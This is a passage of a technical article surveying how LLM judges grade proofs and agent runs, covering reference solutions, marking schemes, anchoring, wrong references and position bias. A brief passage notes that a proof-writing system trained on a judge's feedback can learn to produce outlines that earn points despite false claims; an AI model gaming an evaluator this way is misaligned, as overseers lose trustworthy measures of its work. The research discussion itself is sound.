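*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a group of benchmarks at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of them has 60 proof problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced. Experts and an automatic judge built on Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same 840 proofs by 14 public models. The judge's input included the problem, a reference proof and grading guidelines for that problem. Its average scores for the models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. On 170 of the developers' internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

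These are correlations between averages over 30 problems, so errors on individual proofs can cancel out. A correlation also stays the same if the judge adds a point to every score, and Luong and colleagues report that the judge tends to score too high. They recommend using it alongside human graders when individual marks matter.

IMO-GradingBench, another part of IMO-Bench, tests individual marks on 1,000 proofs graded by experts. The judge sees only the problem and the proof, and classifies the proof as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best of five models, o3, chose the right category 54% of the time, where guessing would get about 25%. The gap between this result and the correlation of 0.93 doesn't show how much a reference helps, because these judges lacked guidelines as well as a reference, and their errors on individual proofs couldn't cancel out.

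*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave newer judges the reference proofs for the same benchmark and a general rubric, but no marking scheme for each problem. The judges only had to decide whether a proof earned at least 6 points. On 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B, which cost about a hundredth as much, agreed 87.5% of the time. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. Grayzel contrasts this with *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, where cheap judges without a reference were about 10% less accurate than expensive ones. The reference may supply some of the mathematics that a weaker judge can't work out.

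Ma and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying what the judge saw while keeping the proofs the same. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions. For each problem, it includes one proof each from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts marked all 435 proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. The table shows the average error, in points, for four of the six judges.

| Judge | Problem only | With reference proof | With marking scheme | With both |
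|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped every judge much more than the reference did. A reference shows a complete proof, but not how many marks a partial proof should get. Giving the judges the reference as well as the scheme made only o3 more accurate. The other five became slightly less accurate, though most of these differences are within the margin of error. All six gave higher marks on average with both than with the scheme alone.

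The best system in the study, ProofGrader, takes the median of five scores from o3, which is given both documents each time. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average and were within one point of them on 78% of proofs. When two experts marked the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

ProofGrader agrees with the experts partly because it uses the same marking scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave a single o3 judge a newly generated scheme for each problem, its average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20. The experts could also consult an AI-written assessment while marking, which may have moved their marks closer to an AI judge's.

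### When the proof departs from the reference

None of these results is broken down by whether the proof follows the reference. Luong and colleagues observe that few olympiad solutions fall completely outside a rubric, so averages are unlikely to reveal a problem with how judges grade proofs that depart from the reference. A judge could reject every such proof and still match the experts well overall.

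In one case, a model solved a geometry problem with an approach entirely different from the reference and the guidelines. The solution's central lemma was false as written because it left out the condition that a certain segment must keep a fixed slope. With that condition added, the lemma is easy to prove and the rest of the solution works. The human grader gave the solution 6 out of 7, but the automatic judge gave it 0.

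The judge was right that the lemma was false, but it treated a repairable omission as fatal. Its instructions also make such a result more likely, because they describe the reference as one valid approach but generally limit credit for partial progress to results that the problem's guidelines mention. The judge can award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so an unfamiliar proof that it doesn't rate as almost correct will usually get 0.

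More flexible instructions help some judges. Ma and colleagues gave judges the reference and marking scheme, and compared an instruction to map valid alternatives onto the scheme with an instruction to penalize any deviation. The flexible instruction worked better for o3, with an average error of 0.96 against 1.10. The strict one worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.23 against 1.34) and o4-mini (1.27 against 1.37). But those two judges tended to score too high, and the strict instruction lowered their marks in general, so their improvement doesn't show that they handled other methods better.

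A more direct remedy is to find a reference that uses the candidate's method. Mahdavi and colleagues collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum. Their system groups the solutions by approach, picks the group most similar to the candidate, and writes a rubric from that group. In the odd-numbers example, the judge would then mark a pairing proof with a rubric written for pairing proofs, which could include an item for the middle term.

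They report that this grades partial progress considerably better than a single prompt without references. But the single prompt was a weak baseline. Its scores were off by 1.76 and 2.32 points on average on two sets of proofs, and giving every proof the average human mark would have been closer. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), which trains models to write proofs, uses the same protocol and checks it on 90 human-graded proofs. A single score from the model Nemotron correlated with the human marks at only 0.56, the average of five scores at 0.73, and a combination of different judges at above 0.8. The protocol would still assign a proof that uses a method nobody posted to the nearest group, and grade it with a rubric for the wrong argument.

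Judges of university-level proofs more often err by scoring them too high. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems and told their 48 experts to give full credit to any complete proof, even one that departed from the reference. Seven LLM judges marked the same proofs with rubrics that the experts had refined. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5's average scores were up to 0.18 too high and Llama 4 Maverick's up to 0.36. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs and the experts passed 67.7%, so Llama must have passed about 70% or more of the proofs the experts failed. *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, uses three human graders for its graduate-level proofs because its researchers don't consider an LLM judge reliable enough alone.

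### When a faulty proof follows the reference

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested judges on proofs like the copied induction. They made 48 candidates by inserting errors into the reference proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing errors that should lower the mark by a set number of points. Two experts agreed on the marks with a weighted kappa of 0.76. In the main comparison, judges that saw the reference and marking scheme stayed below 0.70, and judges that saw only the problem and the proof reached at most 0.53.

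Many of the errors were marks that were too high. Even with both documents and a majority vote over 16 runs, Gemini 3 Pro gave these proofs 1.4 points too many on average, and Kimi-K2.5 gave them 2.2 too many. Of the four judges, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked them too low, by 0.6 points on average.

Resemblance to the reference may be one cause. Ospanov and colleagues ran two smaller Qwen models with and without the two documents on a similar set of proofs, in which a language model had inserted errors. With the documents, the 9-billion-parameter model's scores went from an average of 0.6 points too high to 3.2 too high, and the 27-billion-parameter model's went from 3.4 points too low to 1.5 too high.

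The same two documents had the opposite effect in ProofBench, where o3 scored weak proofs about 1.7 points higher without them. This may be because ProofBench contains models' own attempts, whose faults are easier to see beside a correct proof, while a damaged copy of the reference matches it almost everywhere. But the judges also differed, and the Qwen models ran without a reasoning phase. Giving the same judge both damaged copies of the reference and equally bad proofs by other methods would test this explanation properly.

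ProofGrader sometimes made the same kind of error. Ma and colleagues found that it gave high marks to some proofs whose sections and lemmas mirrored the marking scheme, even though the central claim was false. In one, the model that wrote the proof had rewritten a key condition incorrectly, so that it appeared to hold for a whole range of values. Such errors matter more when a system revises its proofs using a judge's feedback, because it can learn to produce the outline that earns points. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a system for solving competition problems, recommends treating a gap between automatic and human marks as a possible sign that this has happened.

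Requiring several judges to all pass a proof reduces false acceptances but doesn't eliminate them. Grayzel ran three inexpensive judges on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench and accepted a proof only if all three passed it. This rule still accepted 45 proofs that the experts had failed, about one in seven of the proofs it accepted, and it rejected 76 that the experts had passed. Of the 45, 32 had expert marks of 4 or 5, which the judges couldn't award because they had to choose among 0, 1, 6 and 7. Most of the false acceptances were therefore incomplete proofs that had made substantial progress.

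### What a computer-checked proof leaves to judge

If the candidate writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step without a reference, whatever method the proof uses. Lean would accept a formal version of the pairing proof as readily as the induction, and would reject the copied proof because nothing justifies its step from *k* to *k* + 1. If the formal proof is complete, an LLM judge isn't needed to decide whether the argument is valid.

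A person or an LLM judge still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose the problem is to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² for every *n*, but the formal statement says only for *some* *n*. The case *n* = 1 proves that statement, so Lean correctly accepts a proof of the wrong theorem. A statement can also contain assumptions that no number satisfies, such as that *n* is both even and odd, and then any conclusion follows. Comparing the statement with the problem usually takes much less reading than comparing two proofs, but it requires care because a single word or symbol can change the meaning.

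A formal proof also doesn't determine the grade of a proof written in ordinary language. If a model translates the copied induction into Lean and supplies the missing addition of 2*k* + 1, Lean will accept the translation, but the original is still circular. A judge would have to check that the translation makes the same argument without repairing it. If the candidate's proof is unfinished, Lean can confirm the complete parts, but a grader still needs a marking scheme to decide how many points they deserve.

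## How the reference shifts the judge's scores

A reference solution can change a judge's score by supplying knowledge the judge lacks, such as a shop's rule that no refund goes out before an identity check. It can also cause anchoring on the reference, where the judge scores work that resembles the reference higher, and other work lower, than its correctness warrants. In the refund example, knowing the rule helps the judge reject a candidate that issues the refund before the check, while anchoring could make it mark down a candidate for using a different payment tool.

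Both effects change the judge's scores, so counting the changes can't separate them. An experiment has to compare the new scores with correct ones, or test the judge on questions where it already has the needed knowledge.

### Questions the judge can't answer itself

Zheng and colleagues added references to their chatbot judge in 2023 because GPT-4 was bad at grading even simple mathematics. They showed it pairs of answers to 10 mathematics questions, each pair in both orders, and counted it as a failure when GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer. With the default prompt, it failed 14 times out of 20. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, it failed 6 times, often because it repeated a mistake from the answers it was grading. They then had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate call, without seeing the answers, and put that solution in the judging prompt as a reference,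 which reduced the failures to 3.

GPT-4 could work out everything in this reference itself. The reference still helped because GPT-4 wrote it before seeing the candidates' answers, whose errors could have misled it. The method depends on the model solving the problem correctly, and it often didn't. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4's references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, and found that 15 of the references were faulty. Some had the wrong answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

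Krumdick and colleagues then tested how references affect a judge's grading when the judge can and can't answer the question itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with solutions, and the researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each answer received three human verdicts. Five of the models also served as judges, so the human verdicts on a model's own answers show which questions it could answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judges and humans when the judges graded one answer at a time.

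| Judge | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: judge's own reference | Answered wrongly: human reference | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Phi 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
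| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Without a reference, a judge's verdicts were not much better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly. A human reference raised kappa by 0.47 to 0.65 on those questions, but by only 0.12 to 0.23 on questions the judge had answered correctly. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving the judge knowledge it lacks. If a reference mainly made judges reward answers that resemble it, it would be unclear why the gain was so much larger on questions they couldn't answer.

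As in the Agent Planning Benchmark, the human graders could also see the reference, which may have inflated the agreement. Another comparison suggests that this effect is small. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer as the reference and 0.69 with the human one. Both references were correct, and the difference between the last two kappas is about as large as the margins of error. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people need only check model-written references, which usually takes less work than writing them.

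That benchmark also showed a gain from references for agents' plans, with fewer errors of both kinds.

### RefEval and RefMatch

The benefit also depends on what the prompt tells the judge to do with the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) tested two prompts for choosing the better of two chatbot answers. RefEval presents the reference as an example of a successful answer. The judge still decides which candidate follows the user's instruction better, but is told to check facts against the reference and disfavor material that goes beyond it. RefMatch tells the judge to pick the candidate more similar to the reference in meaning and style.

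Eleven open models acted as judges on five datasets of human preferences. GPT-4o wrote the references. The table shows how often the judges picked the answer that people preferred, averaged over both orders of each pair.

| Prompt | Reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Older prompt | None | 72.3% |
| Older prompt with a reference added | Judge's own | 73.3% |
| Older prompt with a reference added | GPT-4o's | 74.0% |
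| Shi and colleagues' prompt | None | 73.7% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o's | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's | 79.1% |

Shi and colleagues report that RefEval gains 6.8 percentage points over the older prompt. Their own prompt without a reference accounts for 1.4 of those points, and the reference and the instructions on using it account for the other 5.4. Adding the same reference to the older prompt, with little guidance on using it, gained only 1.7 points.

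Weaker judges generally gained more, as expected if the reference supplies knowledge. RefEval raised Mistral-7B's accuracy to 69.6%, from 61.2% with the researchers' own prompt without a reference. Llama-3.1-70B improved by only 0.3 points, and Qwen-2.5-14B got slightly worse.

When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, RefEval scored 87.6% and RefMatch 84.6%, compared with 86.8% without a reference. These references gave GPT-4o little or no new knowledge, so RefMatch's 2.2-point drop roughly indicates how much a judge loses by choosing the answer more similar to the reference instead of the better one. The prompts also differ in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure anchoring exactly.

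Better references still helped strong judges. On a set of 319 pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately attractive, GPT-4o scored 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with references it wrote itself, and 88.4% after people corrected the references. The gain from the corrections is about five pairs.

RefEval also raised agreement among the 11 judges from 76.6% to 81.4% of comparisons. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the judges' shared grounding in the reference. But judges anchored to the same reference would also agree more often, even if that reference were wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

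RefEval would need some changes before it could grade agents. Its rule against extra material suits a chatbot answer that should be brief, but in the refund example it would penalize an agent for sending the customer a confirmation email that wasn't in the reference.

Shi and colleagues also tested RefMatch with several references. On four of the datasets, it scored 77.0% with one reference. Running a separate comparison for each reference and taking a majority vote raised this to 77.9%. Putting three references in one prompt and asking for the best match to any of them lowered it to 74.8%. A developer with several references should therefore probably use a separate call for each. But a majority vote isn't always appropriate, because a candidate that takes an uncommon route may match only one reference and lose the vote.

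A judge trained to grade without references may not benefit from being given one. *JudgeLM* (2023) trained small judges on GPT-4's verdicts and found that those trained without references did badly when the prompt contained one, and those trained only with references did badly without them. Mixing both kinds of prompt in training reduced the problem. The problem matters mainly for specialized judges, since general-purpose models have learned from many prompt formats.

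### Counting changed scores

Most of Shi and colleagues' tests only record which answer wins, so they would miss an effect that shifts both answers' scores equally. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) studied judges that score one answer at a time. While evaluating a financial-advice assistant, they had noticed that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

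They describe the judge's prompt as

$$P = (T, I^{*}, [A], R),$$

where *T* is the task description, *I* is the user's instruction with the response to be scored, *A* is a reference answer with its own score, and *R* is the rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5. The brackets mean that the reference is optional, and the asterisk means that *I* never changes. The researchers change *A* or *R*, adjust *T* so that the prompt still makes sense, and see whether the score changes.

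Their baseline prompt has no reference and lists the scores in ascending order. They compare it with each changed prompt *p* using the flip rate (FR) and the mean absolute deviation (MAD):

$$\mathrm{FR}^{(p)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\!\left[s_i^{(p)} \neq s_i^{(0)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{MAD}^{(p)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|s_i^{(p)} - s_i^{(0)}\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of responses, and $s_i^{(0)}$ and $s_i^{(p)}$ are the scores of response *i* under the baseline and the changed prompt. The flip rate is the share of scores that change, and the mean absolute deviation is the average size of the change, counting unchanged scores as zero. If one of four scores moves by one point and another by three, the flip rate is 50% and the mean absolute deviation is 1.

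The table shows flip rates on BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 responses with human scores.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 28.6% | 46.2% | 31.0% |
| Rubric in random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Letters (A to E) as scores | 18.2% | 19.9% | 25.1% | 30.5% | 25.4% |
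| Roman numerals as scores | 16.5% | 19.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Reference with a score of 5 | 45.5% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 35.4% |

Adding a full-mark reference changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores here and 45.6% on FLASK, a similar dataset of 2,001 responses. Across all scores, the average change, ignoring direction, was 0.56 points here and 0.72 on FLASK, on a five-point scale. The scores that changed therefore moved by an average of about 1.2 and 1.6 points.

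GPT-4o generally changed its scores less than the other judges when the researchers altered only the rubric's order or labels. On BiGGen Bench, however, the reference changed more of GPT-4o's scores than of any other judge's. Score changes caused by new labels are arbitrary, because the labels contain no information about the response. A reference contains relevant information, so a good judge should sometimes change its score after reading it.

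Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to limit this, but they don't report a flip rate for running the same prompt twice.

### Why a changed score isn't necessarily an error

The flip rate compares a judge's new score with its earlier one, which may have been wrong. The invented example below shows five responses, their human scores and a judge's scores under three prompts.

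| Response | Human score | No reference | Full-mark reference | Reference marked 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Flip rate** | | | **80%** | **60%** |
| **Average error** | | **1.0** | **0.2** | **1.2** |

The full-mark reference changes more scores than the reference marked 3, but every change brings a score closer to the human one. With the reference marked 3, the judge is useless because it gives every response a 3. A developer who chose the prompt with the lower flip rate would therefore choose the worse prompt.

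Li and colleagues therefore also report how well the judges' scores correlate with human scores. Without a reference, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation (a measure of how similarly two sets of scores rank the responses) was 0.57 on BiGGen Bench and 0.55 on FLASK. With a full-mark reference, it was 0.60 and 0.63. The higher figures come from a majority vote over three runs, so voting may explain part of the gain. But in the researchers' charts, prompts with a full-mark reference also had some of the highest correlations of any they tried.

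The cosmetic changes had little effect on GPT-4o's correlations, even though they changed about a fifth of its scores. Li and colleagues suggest using unconventional labels to improve accuracy, noting that Roman numerals helped GPT-4o in most cases. On FLASK, its correlation rose from 0.5529 to 0.5535. Roman numerals made the correlations of DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges worse in most cases, so their suggestion isn't good general advice.

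Correlation with human scores can't rule out anchoring either, because it stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. A test for anchoring should therefore also report the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ones, separately for work that resembles the reference and work that doesn't.

### References marked 1 to 4

Li and colleagues got clearer evidence that references pull judges' scores by giving the judges imperfect references. For each task, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o wrote an answer to fit the rubric's description of a score from 1 to 4. The other model checked the fit, and they repeated both steps until the answer passed. The judge's prompt then included that answer and its score.

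DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give scores close to the reference's. When the reference was marked 2, for example, their scores moved toward 2. The responses were the same each time, so if one prompt produces many more 2s and another many more 4s, at least one of the prompts must be producing wrong scores.

Li and colleagues changed the text and the label together, so their design doesn't show what causes the shift in scores. A judge might copy the number in the prompt, or it might use the text of a mediocre answer as its standard for ordinary work. Showing the same text with different labels would separate these explanations.

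They recommend using only full-mark references, since these gave the best correlations and distorted the distribution of scores less. The recommendation is sensible, and agent benchmarks usually follow it already because their references are working solutions. But a normal-looking distribution of scores doesn't show that a full-mark reference leaves the judge unbiased. The judge could give too much credit to solutions that copy the reference and too little to correct solutions that take a different approach, and the two errors could cancel out.

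### Tasks with many good answers

Anchoring should do more harm when good answers can differ widely. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a reference helped judges on questions with a single answer but harmed them on news summaries. When judges looked for errors in the summaries, a larger share of their complaints pointed to real errors if they could see the original article. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that improvement.

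The loss likely came from the judges treating differences from the reference summary as errors, although two good summaries can select different facts. Missing information doesn't explain it, because the judges still had the article. The reference summary alone didn't improve their balanced accuracy, which was 0.552 with it and 0.565 with neither the summary nor the article.

Judging an agent's trajectory is more like judging a summary than grading a single-answer question, so here too it helps to state the shop's rules in the prompt and present the reference as only one way to follow them.

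A simple check is to have the judge grade solutions whose quality is already known. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, has its judges grade the reference solution itself, which should score near the top of the scale. They also grade the reference for a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts, which should both score near the bottom. These controls can reveal a judge that is too harsh or too generous, but they don't include a correct solution that differs from the reference. A developer testing the refund judge could therefore add the reordered and other-tool candidates. If these score lower than the reference, the difference estimates the anchoring.

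### Wrong references

A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit correct references to reach a wrong answer while keeping the same style. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' agreement with human graders fell from a kappa of 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with a wrong one, mostly because the judges rejected correct answers. References taken from unrelated questions did not lower agreement (kappa was 0.50), presumably because the judges could see that they were irrelevant.

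References from weaker models do less harm if most of them are right. Shi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B as a judge with references from Tulu-2-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o. Its average accuracy was 83.4%, about the same as without references (83.2%) and lower than with GPT-4o's references (85.6%).

Judges don't always follow a wrong reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges recognize the mistake and grade the answer correctly, but when a judge accepted an answer that contradicted the reference, the cause was usually a reasoning error. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this behavior by replacing the references for factual questions with wrong answers, either random ones of the same type or plausible alternatives. For each question, the judges graded one candidate that matched the new reference and one that matched the original.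 Their task was to grade against the reference provided, so the correct verdicts were to accept the first and reject the second.

The table shows the share of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions. The original references are those for the random-replacement questions.

| Judge | Original reference | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
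| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

With random references, Llama scored below the 50% it would have got by always giving the same verdict. The most common error was rejecting a candidate that matched the reference, because the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the reference, its accuracy hardly changed. This shows that the judges could do the task and failed only when the reference conflicted with what they had learned.

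Judges were more likely to ignore references about stable, well-known facts than references about facts that change quickly. This helps reconcile the two studies. A judge tends to rely on a fact it has learned thoroughly, but on a hard finance problem it has less knowledge with which to reject a plausible but wrong solution. The judges of tool arguments described earlier had even less relevant knowledge and mostly followed the value in the prompt.

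GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets, although Lee and colleagues describe the problem as general. Within the model families they tested, size alone didn't help, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did much better than the ordinary one. Prompting a judge to reason is not a reliable substitute for using a reasoning model. For GPT-4o on SciQ, a step-by-step reasoning prompt reduced the loss caused by plausible references from 22.0 to 17.8 points, but increased the loss caused by random ones from 48.7 to 66.2. Telling the judge more directly to follow the reference reduced the loss caused by random references to 34.1 points.

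A judge should follow a reference that contradicts its knowledge if the reference is right. The reference may be right because it records a recent event or an unusual company rule. If a shop requires staff to check a customer's identity before opening an order, a judge that relies on how shops usually work might wrongly accept an agent that opened the order first. If the reference is wrong, a judge that ignores it gives the correct verdict, but nobody learns that the benchmark contains an error.

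A developer can handle both cases by telling the judge to grade against the reference and to separately report any reason to think the reference is wrong. A person then checks the reported references and corrects the faulty ones before the scores count. This won't catch errors the judge lacks the knowledge to detect, so someone still has to verify the references for the hardest tasks in advance.

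## Position, length, leniency and self-preference

A judge's verdict can also depend on things that have nothing to do with whether the work is correct. Order is the easiest of these to test, because swapping two parts of a prompt changes none of their content. Position bias can arise in the order of:

- two candidates in a pairwise prompt
- several references
- the reference and the candidate
- the score options in a rubric
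- several criteria in one prompt

### Two candidates in one prompt

To test a pairwise judge, researchers show it each pair twice, with the candidates swapped, and count how often it changes its choice. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports these flip rates for JudgeBench, where exactly one answer in each pair is correct. Anthropic's Haiku changed its choice on 29.3% of pairs and GPT-5.6 without reasoning on 9.7%, while judges that reasoned first changed theirs on 1.4% to 2.6%. Reasoning also helps small models. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders 83% of the time without reasoning and 91% with it. Without reasoning, small judges can be very unstable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave conflicting verdicts on 76% of 1,120 pairs.

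Position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey. A standard statistical model shows why. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model gives each candidate a quality *θ*, and one version adds a constant *β* for the candidate that comes first:

$$P(\text{judge picks } A \text{ when } A \text{ comes first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B+\beta)}}$$

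Suppose *β* is 1. If *A* and *B* are equally good, the judge picks *A* 73% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. If *A* is better by 3, the judge picks it 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second, so the same bias changes far fewer verdicts.

None of these experiments tested the same pairs with and without a reference, so they don't show whether a reference makes a pairwise judge less sensitive to order.

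### Running both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) adds a rule for judges that can declare ties, under which an answer wins if it wins in one order and ties in the other.

The invented example below has 100 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong refund run.

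| What the judge does | Pairs | One order, chosen at random | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the correct run in either order | 70 | 70 right | 70 right |
| Picks the wrong run in either order | 10 | 10 wrong | 10 wrong |
| Picks whichever run comes second | 20 | About 10 right, 10 wrong | 20 ties |
| **Total** | **100** | **80 right, 20 wrong** | **70 right, 10 wrong, 20 ties** |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, from 100 to 200, and leaves 20 pairs without a winner. If each tie counts as half a correct verdict, the score is still 80, so the judge is no better at telling good runs from bad ones. But the comparison between agents is fairer. Suppose two agents are equally good and the judge always sees the new agent's run second. With one order, the new agent wins 60 to 40, because it gets all 20 of the pairs that position decides. With both orders, each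 agent wins 40 pairs and they tie on 20.

LLM judges can strongly favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on pairs of news summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 comparisons, and whichever came first both times in only one. If a pair counts as a tie when swapping the order changes the winner, all 795 would be ties.

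Running both orders doesn't correct the verdicts on the 10 pairs where the judge picks the wrong run either way. For example, a judge might favor the pay-first refund over the one made through a different tool because the pay-first run's tool calls match the reference. It would make the same mistake in both orders, and the agreement would make the verdict look more reliable than it is.

Another approach is to estimate the order effect and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) does this for several judges, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the corrected verdicts closer to people's preferences. The human comparisons matter because, even without the order effect, the judge's assessment of each candidate's quality may be wrong.

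### The order of the references

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the order of several references affects a judge's verdict. It used 400 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark that lists several acceptable answers to each question. Each judge saw the references in three different orders, and the study measured how often it gave the same verdict all three times. The larger judges were consistent, but most of the smaller ones were not. Judges were more likely to accept an answer if the matching reference came early in the list. Llama 2 7B, for example, accepted "Granite City" as a name for Aberdeen with one order and rejected it with another.

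These references were short names and phrases. The effect could be larger with full solutions, where a long first reference may separate the candidate from the reference it matches. This is another reason to use a separate call for each reference.

Researchers don't seem to have measured whether placing the reference before or after the candidate affects the judge's scores. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) puts the reference first in all its prompts, while other judge prompts put the candidate first. The order could matter because most language models process each word using only the text before it, so putting the reference first lets the model relate each step of the candidate to the reference as it processes that step. Developers can test for an effect by grading the same runs in both orders.

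### The order of score options

Even with a single candidate, choosing a score from a rubric resembles answering a multiple-choice question. Li and colleagues found that reordering the rubric changes many scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) later tested whether judges favor particular positions in the rubric.

The test used ten orders of a five-point rubric. Five start at a different score and count up (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and five count down, so each score appears twice in each position. A judge that gives a response a 4 in every order will therefore choose each position twice. Whatever the response, a judge without position bias should choose each position 20% of the time.

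Six open models graded responses from four datasets. Their prompts included a full-mark reference for MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench (chatbot answers), but not for SummEval (news summaries) or HANNA (short stories). The table shows how often the judges chose the first and last places on two of these datasets.

| Judge | SummEval: first | SummEval: last | MT-Bench: first | MT-Bench: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
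| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 23.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.3% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 19.9% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 18.9% | 26.2% |

The direction of position bias depends on the model. GPT-OSS-20B favors the first position and Gemma-3-27B the last, while GPT-OSS-120B is nearly neutral. Gemma's bias is weaker on MT-Bench, where it had a reference, but this isn't good evidence that references help, because the tasks also differ. GPT-OSS-20B was also about as biased on Vicuna-Bench, with a reference, as on SummEval. A proper test would compare judgments of the same responses with and without the reference.

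Reducing the rubric to two options made five of the six judges more biased. Gemma-3-27B's average bias with two options corresponds to choosing one position about 59% of the time and the other 41%. This matters for agent judges, which often have to choose between "correct" and "incorrect". However, Xu and colleagues took the two options' descriptions from the original five-point rubric. A mediocre response may fit neither description well, so position can have more influence on the judge's choice.

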